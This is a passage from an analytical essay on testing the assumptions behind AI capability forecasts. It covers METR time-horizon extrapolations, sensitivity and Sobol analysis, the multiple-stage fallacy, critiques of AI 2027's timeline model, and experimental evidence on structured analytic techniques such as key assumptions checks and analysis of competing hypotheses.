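The two claims also leave a wide gap between them, and a doubling time of six and a half months, METR's figure for its whole record, would make both false. A minister might give 40% to continued doubling at the recent pace, 30% to a middle case between that and a sharp slowdown, 20% to the sharp slowdown and 10% to faster growth. If she halves her confidence in the recent pace after working through the first register, she has 20 percentage points to reassign. Dividing them among the other three cases in proportion to their current probabilities raises the sharp slowdown only to about 27%, while the middle case rises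 to 40% and becomes the most likely. If she then checks the slowdown as strictly, its probability may well fall back to 20%. A minister who had never written down the middle case might have given all 20 points to the slowdown.

Forecasters have erred in both directions within a short time. ryan_greenblatt had taken seriously some arguments that METR's horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. The horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Five months later, Cotra made the forecast she soon considered too slow. A reviewer who questioned only the assumptions behind fast progress would have been useful in the summer of 2025 but harmful the following January.

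### Causes missing from the list

A table with ten rows can look complete. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what such a list leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers break a failure down into its possible causes. A negated claim with its answers is a fault tree for a projection. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

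People who saw the whole tree attributed 39 failures to the starting system, ignition and vandalism, and 8 to "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have attributed about 47 failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14. They assigned most of the rest to the causes still listed, and the number attributed to the battery rose from 26 to 43. When the researchers instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, participants attributed 23 failures to "all other problems" when it should have been 61. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

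Forgetting may not explain all of this. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system could reasonably count a faulty starter as a battery problem, so she has reclassified the cause rather than overlooked it. Similarly, a reader of a register might file a failed power grid under Computing power or under Shocks.

The researchers also found that adding detail to the tree made little difference, but that splitting one branch into two made its causes seem more important. Similarly, giving the first register separate rows for chips, electricity, money and data would probably make a slowdown look more likely, although nothing about the world had changed. Both sides should therefore describe their premises in about the same detail, and nobody should compare the claims by counting rows.

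An "everything else" row stops the listed causes from using up all the probability of failure and reminds the owner to look for others. But the participants in 1978 had such a row too, and gave it only about a third of the probability it should have had. The experiments don't justify trebling a forecaster's own figure, because the researchers deliberately removed large, familiar causes, most of which a careful forecaster will already have listed. Her missing causes may instead be ones that nobody has thought of, and a correction factor from the car experiments doesn't apply to those.

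She can roughly estimate how many causes are missing by asking someone else to make his own list before seeing hers. Suppose she lists ten causes and he lists eight, with four in common. He found four of her ten, or 40%. If his eight are also 40% of all the causes, there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 14, so about six are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because two people who read the same blogs tend to think of the same causes.

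## Calculating how much a projection depends on each assumption

Nine of the ten impact ratings in the register for continued doubling came out red. A forecaster can rank the entries more finely by calculating how far each assumption would move the result. If the time horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

There are 49.3 months between METR's update of 20 November 2026 and the end of 2030. With a doubling time of seven months, that is about seven doublings, which would turn the 40 hours that Faisal reports into about 5,300 hours. A doubling time of four months gives 12.3 doublings and about 207,000 hours, 39 times as much.

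The same calculation in February 2026 would have started from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 and covered 58 months. It would have given 3,700 hours and 278,000 hours, a 74-fold gap. Since then, replacing nine months of extrapolation with measurements was enough to nearly halve that ratio.

Those two levels don't give a reliable estimate of the pace, because METR changed its tasks in between and the February figure is uncertain. Going from 12 hours to 40 in nine months means a doubling every 5.2 months, much slower than the reported 3.6. But Cotra gives the 95% interval for the February figure as 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be 3.1 months, and starting from 66 hours, the horizon would have shrunk.

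The formula also shows that a factor-of-two error in the starting level makes the result wrong by a factor of two at any later date, whereas an error in the pace compounds. ErnestScribbler called METR's doubling time robust, to within 10%, and the horizons much less so. Over one year, the doubling time is indeed the smaller concern, because a 10% error in a 3.6-month doubling time changes the result by less than 30%. By the end of 2030, however, a doubling time 10% longer divides the horizon by 2.4 and one 10% shorter multiplies it by 2.9, so the doubling time then matters as much as the starting horizon.

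### One-at-a-time tests and interactions

The simplest sensitivity test changes one assumption and leaves the others at their expected values. The table shows this test for the easier claim, that AI systems will complete 2,000-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by the end of 2030, except in the last row, which changes two assumptions together.

| Change from the base case | Horizon at the end of 2030 | 2,000-hour claim |
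|---|---|---|
| None (40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months) | 270 working years | Holds |
| Starting level 2.3 times lower | 120 working years | Holds |
| Doubling every seven months | 2.7 working years | Holds |
| One-year halt | 26 working years | Holds |
| Doubling every seven months *and* a one-year halt | 0.8 working years | Fails |

No single change makes the claim false, but the slower pace and the halt together do. A forecaster who stopped at the fourth row might therefore mark both as harmless. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one assumption depends on the value of another. A one-year halt divides the horizon by ten if it would otherwise have doubled every 3.6 months, but only by 3.3 if it would have doubled every seven. The smaller reduction is still enough to make the claim false in the slow case, because the horizon there exceeds what the claim requires by a smaller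 margin.

Testing assumptions in pairs would show how the projection changes when two fail together. A register with ten entries has 45 pairs, and the forecaster can start with those that a single event could undermine. For example, a financial crisis could slow the growth of computing power and also make a leading developer stop training.

Variance-based methods go further by letting all the assumptions vary at once. The forecaster gives each input a range, runs the model thousands of times with random values, and asks how much of the spread in the results comes from each input. The usual measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If $Y$ is the result and $X_i$ one of the inputs, the first-order index is

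$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

An input's first-order index is the share of the projection's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's true value. The total index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. It equals the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew the true value of every other input.

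Suppose that the slower pace and the one-year halt each have a 50% chance, independently of each other. The 2,000-hour claim fails only if both happen, so it has a 25% chance of failing. Learning the pace would move her probability of failure to either zero or 50%, which accounts for a third of the variance. Learning about the halt accounts for another third, and the interaction between the two accounts for the rest. Each input therefore has a first-order index of one third and a total index of two thirds. A one-at-a-time test misses inputs with a low first-order index and a high total index.

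Sobol indices depend heavily on the range assigned to each input. For example, a projection might depend on the starting level and the pace, with each spread evenly over its range and the result counted in doublings so that the largest values don't dominate the variance. If the level could be off by a factor of 2.3 and the doubling time could be anything from 3.6 to seven months, the pace accounts for about 88% of the variance. If the doubling time could only be 10% off, that share falls to 57%. A forecaster who is overconfident about the pace will therefore underestimate how much it matters. The standard indices also assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of the assumptions in a register.

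### From a conditional to an unconditional probability

Sensitivity tests show what would happen if an assumption failed, but a forecast also has to allow for how likely that is. Let $H$ be the claim and let $A$ mean that all the listed assumptions hold. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a forecaster lists four assumptions behind the 2,000-hour claim: computing power keeps growing, algorithms keep improving, nothing halts development for long, and METR can still measure the result. She thinks each assumption is 90% likely to hold, and that the claim is 80% likely if all four hold and 20% likely otherwise. These numbers don't determine $P(H)$, the overall probability of the claim, because it also depends on whether the assumptions tend to fail together.

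| How the four assumptions are related | P(A) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| They all hold or all fail | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| They are independent | 0.656 | 0.59 |
| No two ever fail together | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first and last rows are the limits. The four assumptions can't all hold more often than the least likely one does, so the maximum is 0.90. The minimum is one minus the sum of the four chances of failure (0.1 each), or zero if that sum is more than one. With ten assumptions at 90% each, P(A) can be anything from 0 to 0.90, so P(H) ranges from 0.20 to 0.74. Independence would make P(A) 0.35. The longer the list, the more the answer depends on how the assumptions are related to each other, which most lists don't record.

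She can record it by going through the list in order and estimating the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones hold. If investors are still paying for enormous training runs, they are probably paying for research on algorithms too, so she might give the second assumption 0.95 instead of 0.9. With 0.9 for the first assumption and 0.95 for each of the others, P(A) is 0.77 and P(H) is 0.66.

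The second term of the formula is easy to neglect. Omitting it in the independent case would give 0.52 instead of 0.59. Raising P(H | not A) from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the answer to 0.70, and 0.5 may well be more reasonable here, since the 2,000-hour claim still holds in many cases where only one assumption fails. If the four assumptions are independent, only one fails in 85% of the cases where A is false. If they always fail together, A is false only when all four fail, and even 0.2 may be too high. Strictly speaking, the forecaster should therefore reconsider P(H | not A) for each row of the table.

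### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* criticizes this whole style of calculation, arguing that breaking an event into many necessary stages tends to make it look far too unlikely. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each would come to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't refute a 2% forecast, but Yudkowsky's objection is to the method.

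The main error he describes is multiplying the wrong probabilities. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) quotes him suggesting that Silver probably imagined the later stages with the Trump of 2015 in mind. A candidate who had already won that many delegates would have been much stronger than Silver then believed Trump to be, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities. Similarly, if AI's time horizon has doubled on schedule until 2029, the forecaster has learned that the shortages she feared were not so serious, and she should be more confident about 2030 than she is today.

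A stage may also be optional. If companies can make progress with either more computing power or better algorithms, a list that requires both leaves out the cases where one is enough.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, and the resulting error compounds over a long list of stages. If ten stages should each get 98%, the product is 82%, but someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 35%. The reference page *Multiple Stage Fallacy* adds that readers of research on overconfidence are especially prone to this error. In late March 2016, a prediction market put Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 75%, which might have reflected an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the market, that 90% could easily have seemed overconfident.

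The obvious reply is that the multiplication is a theorem. For any three statements,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

so any mistake must be in the numbers or in the choice of stages. That's correct, but it doesn't rescue the method in practice if people reliably get the numbers wrong. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes this stronger charge: multiplying stages gives systematically low answers even for someone who intends to use conditional probabilities. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely right. The charge also has a cost. Anyone with a long and speculative argument can wave away a low product by naming the fallacy, although sometimes the product is low because the argument really does need everything to go right. The Washington sniper investigators, for example, had to be right about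 all five premises for their profile to be right.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many separate ways for it to happen and slightly overestimate the probability of each. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but if the right figure is 5% each, the chance is 40%. The calculation is the same for a register, because ten assumptions that are each 90% likely to hold are also ten possible failures at 10% each. A sceptic who lists threats to a trend can therefore make both errors in a single table.

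Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the conclusion needs every stage and each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened. If the conclusion could come true without some stage, the second term of the formula for P(H) covers that case. A forecaster can check her numbers by splitting an assumption into parts. Suppose she gave the assumption about computing power 90% and now divides it into chips and electricity. The two new probabilities have to multiply to 90%, for instance 95% and about 95%. If she gives each part 90%, the total drops to 81% although she has learned nothing new. It also helps to estimate the whole claim directly before multiplying. A large gap between that estimate and the product shows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which.

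### Uncertainty about the form of the model

All the calculations so far assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. Changing this assumption can alter the projection more than changing any number in the formula. Every case in the table starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and has a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Length of each later doubling | Date of passing 2,000 hours | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
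|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | January 2029 | 11 working years |
| The same | July 2028 | 270 working years |
| 5% shorter | May 2028 | 120,000 working years |
| 10% shorter | March 2028 | Infinite since November 2029 |

The dates in the middle column lie within ten months of each other, while the values in the last column range from 11 years to infinity. A forecaster who doesn't know which rule is right can still usefully estimate when a nearby threshold will be crossed, but she should claim much less about the level in 2030.

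The rule that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last was central to the dispute over AI 2027's timelines model. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the model's structure in detail. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, and had written most of the critique before the AI 2027 team updated the model in June 2025. titotal judged that the update addressed some of the objections but that most still applied. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of imperfect models but agrees that the accelerating curve was unjustified. Its author had earlier found the curve suspicious and run the code with its probability set to about zero, but had not noticed how strangely the curve behaved.

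Part of the disagreement was about how closely a model must fit past data. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomed the challenge but thought titotal demanded too close a match in several places. He has a point, since a model can miss some old data and still be right about what drives progress. But when a model's result depends this much on a curve, the fit to past data is one of the few checks available. METR ran such a check on models released from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like the accelerating curve in AI 2027, reaches infinity at a finite date. That was evidence against the accelerating curve when AI 2027 came out, but the doubling time has since shortened, so the old result should not settle the question now.

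A fairer way to compare curves is to hold out some of the data, fit each curve to the rest and score its predictions of the held-out part. Fithian did this for the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty, and his more flexible curve predicted better than METR's straight line. But this method cannot yet test the curves on tasks that take a year, because there are no results to hold out.

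The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has since replaced the model and revised the new one several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update switched to METR's revised tasks and added new AI models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a steady trend, the shorter required horizon brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. That requirement is a judgment that can't be derived from the measured rate of progress, and Kokotajlo changed it because of how impressive Claude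 Opus 4.6 was.

By August the team had conceded problems with the model's form. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The uplift method extrapolates the amount by which this factor exceeds one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, and the forecaster estimates how long that excess takes to double. This avoids having to decide what time horizon an automated coder needs, but it still assumes a curve.

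Simplifying a model can also change its forecast. Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters, and according to METR, his version predicted in February 2026 that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032. This milestone is more demanding than an automated coder, so the simplification explains only part of the gap between the two models' dates.

The full model failed a test in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They responded partly by filtering the model's simulated futures, keeping only those that matched the new estimate. In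 these, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" (the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI) was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering is the right procedure if the model's form is correct, but a result that the model called very unlikely is also evidence that the form is wrong. Suppose somebody had been 80% sure of the form, and that the alternatives gave such a speed-up a 30% chance. After seeing it, she should be only

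$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.30} \approx 35\%$$

sure. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations. Lifland and colleagues did look for errors in the model, though they reached no strong conclusions, and their own forecasts drew on all the methods. The 1.7 is uncertain too, and near the bottom of METR's range for the total speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, the model would have little to explain.

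A forecaster can account for uncertainty about the curve's form by giving each curve a weight. Suppose she gives 50% to steady doublings, 25% to doublings that lengthen by 10% and 25% to doublings that shorten by 10%. All three curves pass 2,000 hours before the end of 2030, so the form is not a key assumption for that claim. For tasks that take a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, the lengthening curve falls short, so the probability is 75% if her other assumptions hold. She shouldn't average the horizons, because one of them is infinite. She also has to add any other curve she takes seriously, such as one that levels off, because leaving it out gives it a weight of zero.

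## Trials of structured techniques with analysts and groups

A forecast calculated from a register can be no better than the probabilities the forecaster enters. A key assumptions check is supposed to make those probabilities more realistic, but there appears to be no published trial of whether it does. Such a trial would be simple to design. Researchers would ask two groups of forecasters the same questions, have one group run the check while the other spent the same amount of time thinking in its own way, and later compare both groups' probabilities with what happened.

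Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, searched for evidence on 12 core structured techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong support for three: analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The key assumptions check is not among the three, though he probably looked for evidence on it, since the CIA's primer, which includes the check, also has 12 techniques. The support for analysis of competing hypotheses has since become doubtful, because about six experiments have tested it and together they show little or no overall benefit.

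When Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency, one in three reported never using structured techniques. Analysts who had been through training or saw value in the techniques used them more. He found no significant link between use and time pressure, even though lack of time is the usual explanation for not using them. A shorter check may therefore not be enough to persuade analysts who doubt that it works.

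### RAND's review of 63 intelligence products

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a pilot review of 63 finished intelligence products. Analysts had visibly used a structured technique in 18 of them.

| Sample | Products | Using a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
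| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and DIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it. The reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the 29 CIA assessments, because almost all had a note explaining how the analysts had done the research.

One of the CIA assessments rested largely on a key assumptions check. It identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment and gave the evidence for and against each one, the gaps in the information, and the consequences if the assumption was wrong. It also covered whether each assumption had once been true but no longer was. For each assumption, an appendix recorded the level of confidence, any dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it. The appendix was close to an assumption register, though it apparently didn't list owners or review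 dates. Artner and colleagues thought the assessment would help specialists developing strategy, but probably not a senior official who wanted a single most likely outcome.

The reviewers thought that analysts who used structured techniques generally separated assumptions from judgments more clearly, especially when they had explicitly checked their assumptions. These analysts also considered a wider range of outcomes. CIA analysts who used no structured technique mostly gave a single outcome and took for granted that current conditions or trends would continue. Many National Intelligence Council papers listed key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses, so readers could not see what would follow if an assumption was wrong.

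The techniques may not have caused these differences, because analysts with more skill or time may have been more likely to use them. The reviewers could also see which papers used a technique when they judged quality.

Artner and colleagues did not examine accuracy, and measuring calibration requires knowing what happened. Suppose one analyst gives each of a series of events a 90% chance and states no assumptions, while another sets out four assumptions and gives each event 60%. If nine in ten of the events happen, the first analyst is much better calibrated, but a reviewer who scored only the reasoning would prefer the second.

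### The competing-hypotheses experiments

The evidence on analysis of competing hypotheses is better. Analysts rank the hypotheses by adding up only the marks for inconsistent evidence, and they treat the hypothesis with the fewest such marks as the most likely.

The main trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses and then used it on a test problem. The other half were trained only afterwards and could solve the problem however they liked. Two papers report the results, and they count as one trial because they describe the same analysts. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the analysts' written workings, and *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski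 and Dhami, 2018) examines the probabilities they gave at the end.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each of these was in each tribe. If the facts are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he is a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda. An analyst has good reason to choose the Conda only after combining the population shares with the 12 facts, because the Dengo are the largest tribe and the facts alone narrowly favour the Acanda, the smallest.

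| Result | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested the conclusion against changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

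The technique did not help analysts find the right tribe. Those who used it gave slightly less accurate probabilities than those who did not, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did badly. An analyst who wrote 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 0.14, so moving away from 25% mostly made the analysts' estimates less accurate. Their errors were large partly because their four probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

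Analysts using the technique were much better only at judging how useful each fact was. The correlation between their ratings and a statistical measure of usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 in the other group. But those who rated the facts best were no more accurate about the tribe. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the technique makes people look closely at each piece of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the pieces.

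The researchers had more success by correcting the answers afterwards. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100% and then averaged them across all 50 analysts. This reduced the error by 61%, from 0.23 to 0.09, and averaging just three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging. Some of the improvement was arithmetical, because averages of random numbers also move towards 25% for each tribe. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging random numbers did not. For a register, this suggests asking three people separately for the probability of each assumption instead of asking one person to follow a longer procedure.

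Smaller and older trials gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two controlled experiments from 2000 with analysts at military intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. Dhami and colleagues summarise a study of 24 people in which analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among those with no experience of analysis. This was partly because the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with.

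More recently, researchers tested the technique's table by itself. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, laid out in one of three ways. When the hypotheses were in columns, as the technique prescribes, or the evidence was in plain text, most people chose the answer that suggested they had counted only supporting evidence. Most did not when the hypotheses were in rows. The standard layout may therefore be a poor one, although the participants were mostly young students and the problems were small.

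The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, all in the standard layout, to find out how common confirmation bias was. Judging by their answers, 41 weighed evidence on both sides, 12 counted only supporting evidence, and nine counted only contradicting evidence, as the technique instructs. When the reliability of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, compared with a third of those who counted only contradicting evidence. The study had no comparison group, so it is not a trial of the technique. But if most analysts already weigh both sides, a rule against considering supporting evidence could easily make their judgments worse.

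### What carries over to assumption checks

The most relevant result for a key assumptions check is that 15 of the 25 trained analysts tested their conclusion against changed assumptions, while only one of the others did. People evidently question their assumptions more when a procedure requires it, but the trained analysts in this trial were no more accurate than the others.

The analysts had hardly any false assumptions to find, because the researchers told them that the captive had taken a truth serum, that he belonged to one of the four tribes, and that all the percentages were correct. In the Washington sniper case, by contrast, three of the investigators' five premises were false. Questioning premises can't improve an answer when they are all true, so the trial could not have shown the main supposed benefit of a key assumptions check.

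Dhami and colleagues expect the technique to do even worse on real problems, which are messier. That is a reasonable guess about a rule for adding up evidence, but it is less convincing for an assumptions check, because analysts are most likely to rely on a false assumption when a problem is messy.

The trial was also small. If the technique had raised the share of correct answers from a third to a half, an experiment with 25 people in each group would have detected the improvement only about one time in four. The result therefore rules out a very large benefit, but the technique could still have a smaller, useful one.

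A key assumptions check has no rule for ignoring supporting evidence, so it avoids some faults of analysis of competing hypotheses, but it may well share others. Only five of the 25 analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the technique required. People with half a day of training in assumption checks may be just as selective about which steps they follow.

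Analysts may also neglect base rates. Few of the trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, and the technique included no guidance on doing so. The five questions in a key assumptions check don't cover how often similar premises have failed either. For a claim that METR's trend will continue until the end of 2030, an analyst could also look up how often other exponential trends have lasted another four years.

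Rough rating scales cause problems in both methods. In an example adapted from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree about the evidence but reach different conclusions because they use the scale differently. All three think that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. They score weak contradictions as 1 and strong ones as 2, and prefer the hypothesis with the lower total. A gets 5 points from each of them. An analyst who readily uses the higher score gives B 6 points and prefers A. One who reserves it for extreme cases gives B 3 points and prefers B. The third scores two of the items against B as 2 and one as 1, so the hypotheses tie.

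Two reviewers who agree on how good the evidence is can still give different red, amber or green ratings, because they may draw the line between amber and red in different places. A register is safer if it also gives a probability or a range, which readers can compare directly.

### Surfacing assumptions in groups

Management researchers have studied something closer to a key assumptions check. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed a method called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. An organisation divides people into groups so that members of the same group think alike but the groups differ from each other. Each group takes a different strategy, lists everyone who could affect it, such as customers, suppliers and regulators, and identifies what it must assume about each of them for the strategy to succeed. The group then charts these assumptions by importance and certainty, much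 as in a red-red rating. Afterwards the groups debate the important but uncertain assumptions and try to agree on a revised set.

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups of business students to analyse a company's strategy. In dialectical inquiry, which grew out of Mason's work, part of the group made a recommendation and the rest developed a rival one from opposing assumptions. In devil's advocacy, part of the group made a recommendation and the rest criticised it without offering another. The remaining groups discussed the case until they agreed.

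Judges then scored the quality of the recommendations and assumptions. The two methods that forced people to disagree produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, students in the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decisions.

This is the closest experimental support for a key assumptions check, because judges scored the assumptions themselves and the comparison groups also discussed the case. It suggests that people find better assumptions when someone has to argue from different ones. But the scores were opinions about a classroom exercise. The students did not make probability forecasts that anyone could check later, so the experiment does not show whether better assumptions improve calibration.

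Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily get people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred. This is probably because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, so the group can answer a few objections and feel that its view has been tested. Someone who really holds the opposing view is harder to dismiss. For example, a forecaster testing the assumption that benchmark results carry over to ordinary work would do better to invite Naam than to ask a colleague to argue his position.

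Groups may also find fewer assumptions if they start by talking. Coulthart concluded from his review that working face to face reduces creativity, while conflict tends to improve analysis. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the first conclusion. Both conclusions are consistent with having people list assumptions alone and meet only to argue about them.

### Transparency and accuracy

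Defenders of structured techniques often reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques are valuable to military users because they let a commander see the assumptions, indicators and alternative hypotheses behind an estimate and judge how robust it is. Artner and colleagues similarly compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, who help a coach beat the other team rather than predict the score.

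In 2005, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answered that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several possible futures for policymakers, not to predict which one will happen.

This defence is fair if a technique is offered only as a way to provide transparency, but the agencies have claimed more. The CIA's primer states that analysis of competing hypotheses "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence for this. They also report that trainers often think analysts have nothing to lose by using structured techniques.

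Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock disputed that view in 2018, arguing that biases come in opposing pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, while the techniques usually push in only one direction. Suppose a check leads a forecaster to lower all her 70% forecasts to 60%. If half of the events happen, her expected Brier score improves from 0.29 to 0.26. But if 85% of them happen, it worsens from 0.15 to 0.19. The second case is plausible, since Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in their forecasts. An organisation should therefore score some of its past forecasts before deciding that its analysts should be less confident.

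Chang and his colleagues also argued that dividing a judgment into steps can make it less consistent. Each step needs another subjective decision, which two analysts, or the same analyst on two days, may make differently. A procedure with many steps can look objective and still give results that vary from one user to the next.

The technique's transparency is also questionable. In the British trial, nine of the 25 analysts who used it reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. A commander reading one of those tables would have seen a clear explanation that did not support the analyst's answer. Among the untrained analysts, the conclusion matched the workings in every case that Dhami and colleagues could compare.

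Making assumptions visible can be worth the effort if somebody examines them. Publishing the code of AI 2027's model allowed critics to find mistakes and contributed to later corrections, though it did not make the original forecast more accurate. A key assumptions check could be useful in the same way. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of readers the same forecast, one with its list of assumptions and one without, and comparing how well each group spots a false premise.

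## Experiments on the separate steps

Psychologists have separately tested most steps of a key assumptions check. They have asked people to argue against their own view, name what they don't know, imagine failure and spread probability over several outcomes. The participants mostly answered trivia questions or predicted sports results, so it was soon clear who was right. The researchers mostly measured confidence, which can fall without judgment improving.

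### Lower confidence and better discrimination

A forecaster can improve her Brier score by becoming less certain. She can also improve it through better discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to statements that are true than to statements that are false. Suppose she gives every statement a probability of either 0.5 + *c* or 0.5 − *c*, and the truth lies on the side she favours in a share *p* of cases. Her expected Brier score is

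$$0.25 + c^2 - c(2p - 1)$$

If she favours the right side 60% of the time and always says 90% or 10%, so that *c* is 0.4, she scores 0.33. If she says 60% or 40% instead, her score improves to 0.24, the best that any level of confidence can achieve with the same knowledge. If she keeps saying 90% or 10% but learns enough to favour the right side 80% of the time, she scores 0.17.

Lowering a forecaster's confidence is enough for someone who only wants to know how far to trust her. But a ministry that can prepare for only one of ten possible AI developments will choose the same one whether she gives it 90% or 60%, as long as her ranking stays the same. To choose better, the ministry needs her to get better at distinguishing the developments that will happen from those that won't.

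### Listing reasons against one's own view

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave volunteers a task much like the third step of the check, in which a group challenges each premise. The volunteers answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and estimated the probability that they were right. They answered ten questions this way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, spending about three minutes on each question.

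| Result for 68 volunteers | Ordinary way | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points because confidence fell by 2.3 points and the share of correct answers rose by 4.0 points, though that rise could be due to chance.

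In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues found that only the reason against improved calibration, while writing a reason in favour had almost no effect. "Consider the alternative" has since become a classic remedy for overconfidence.

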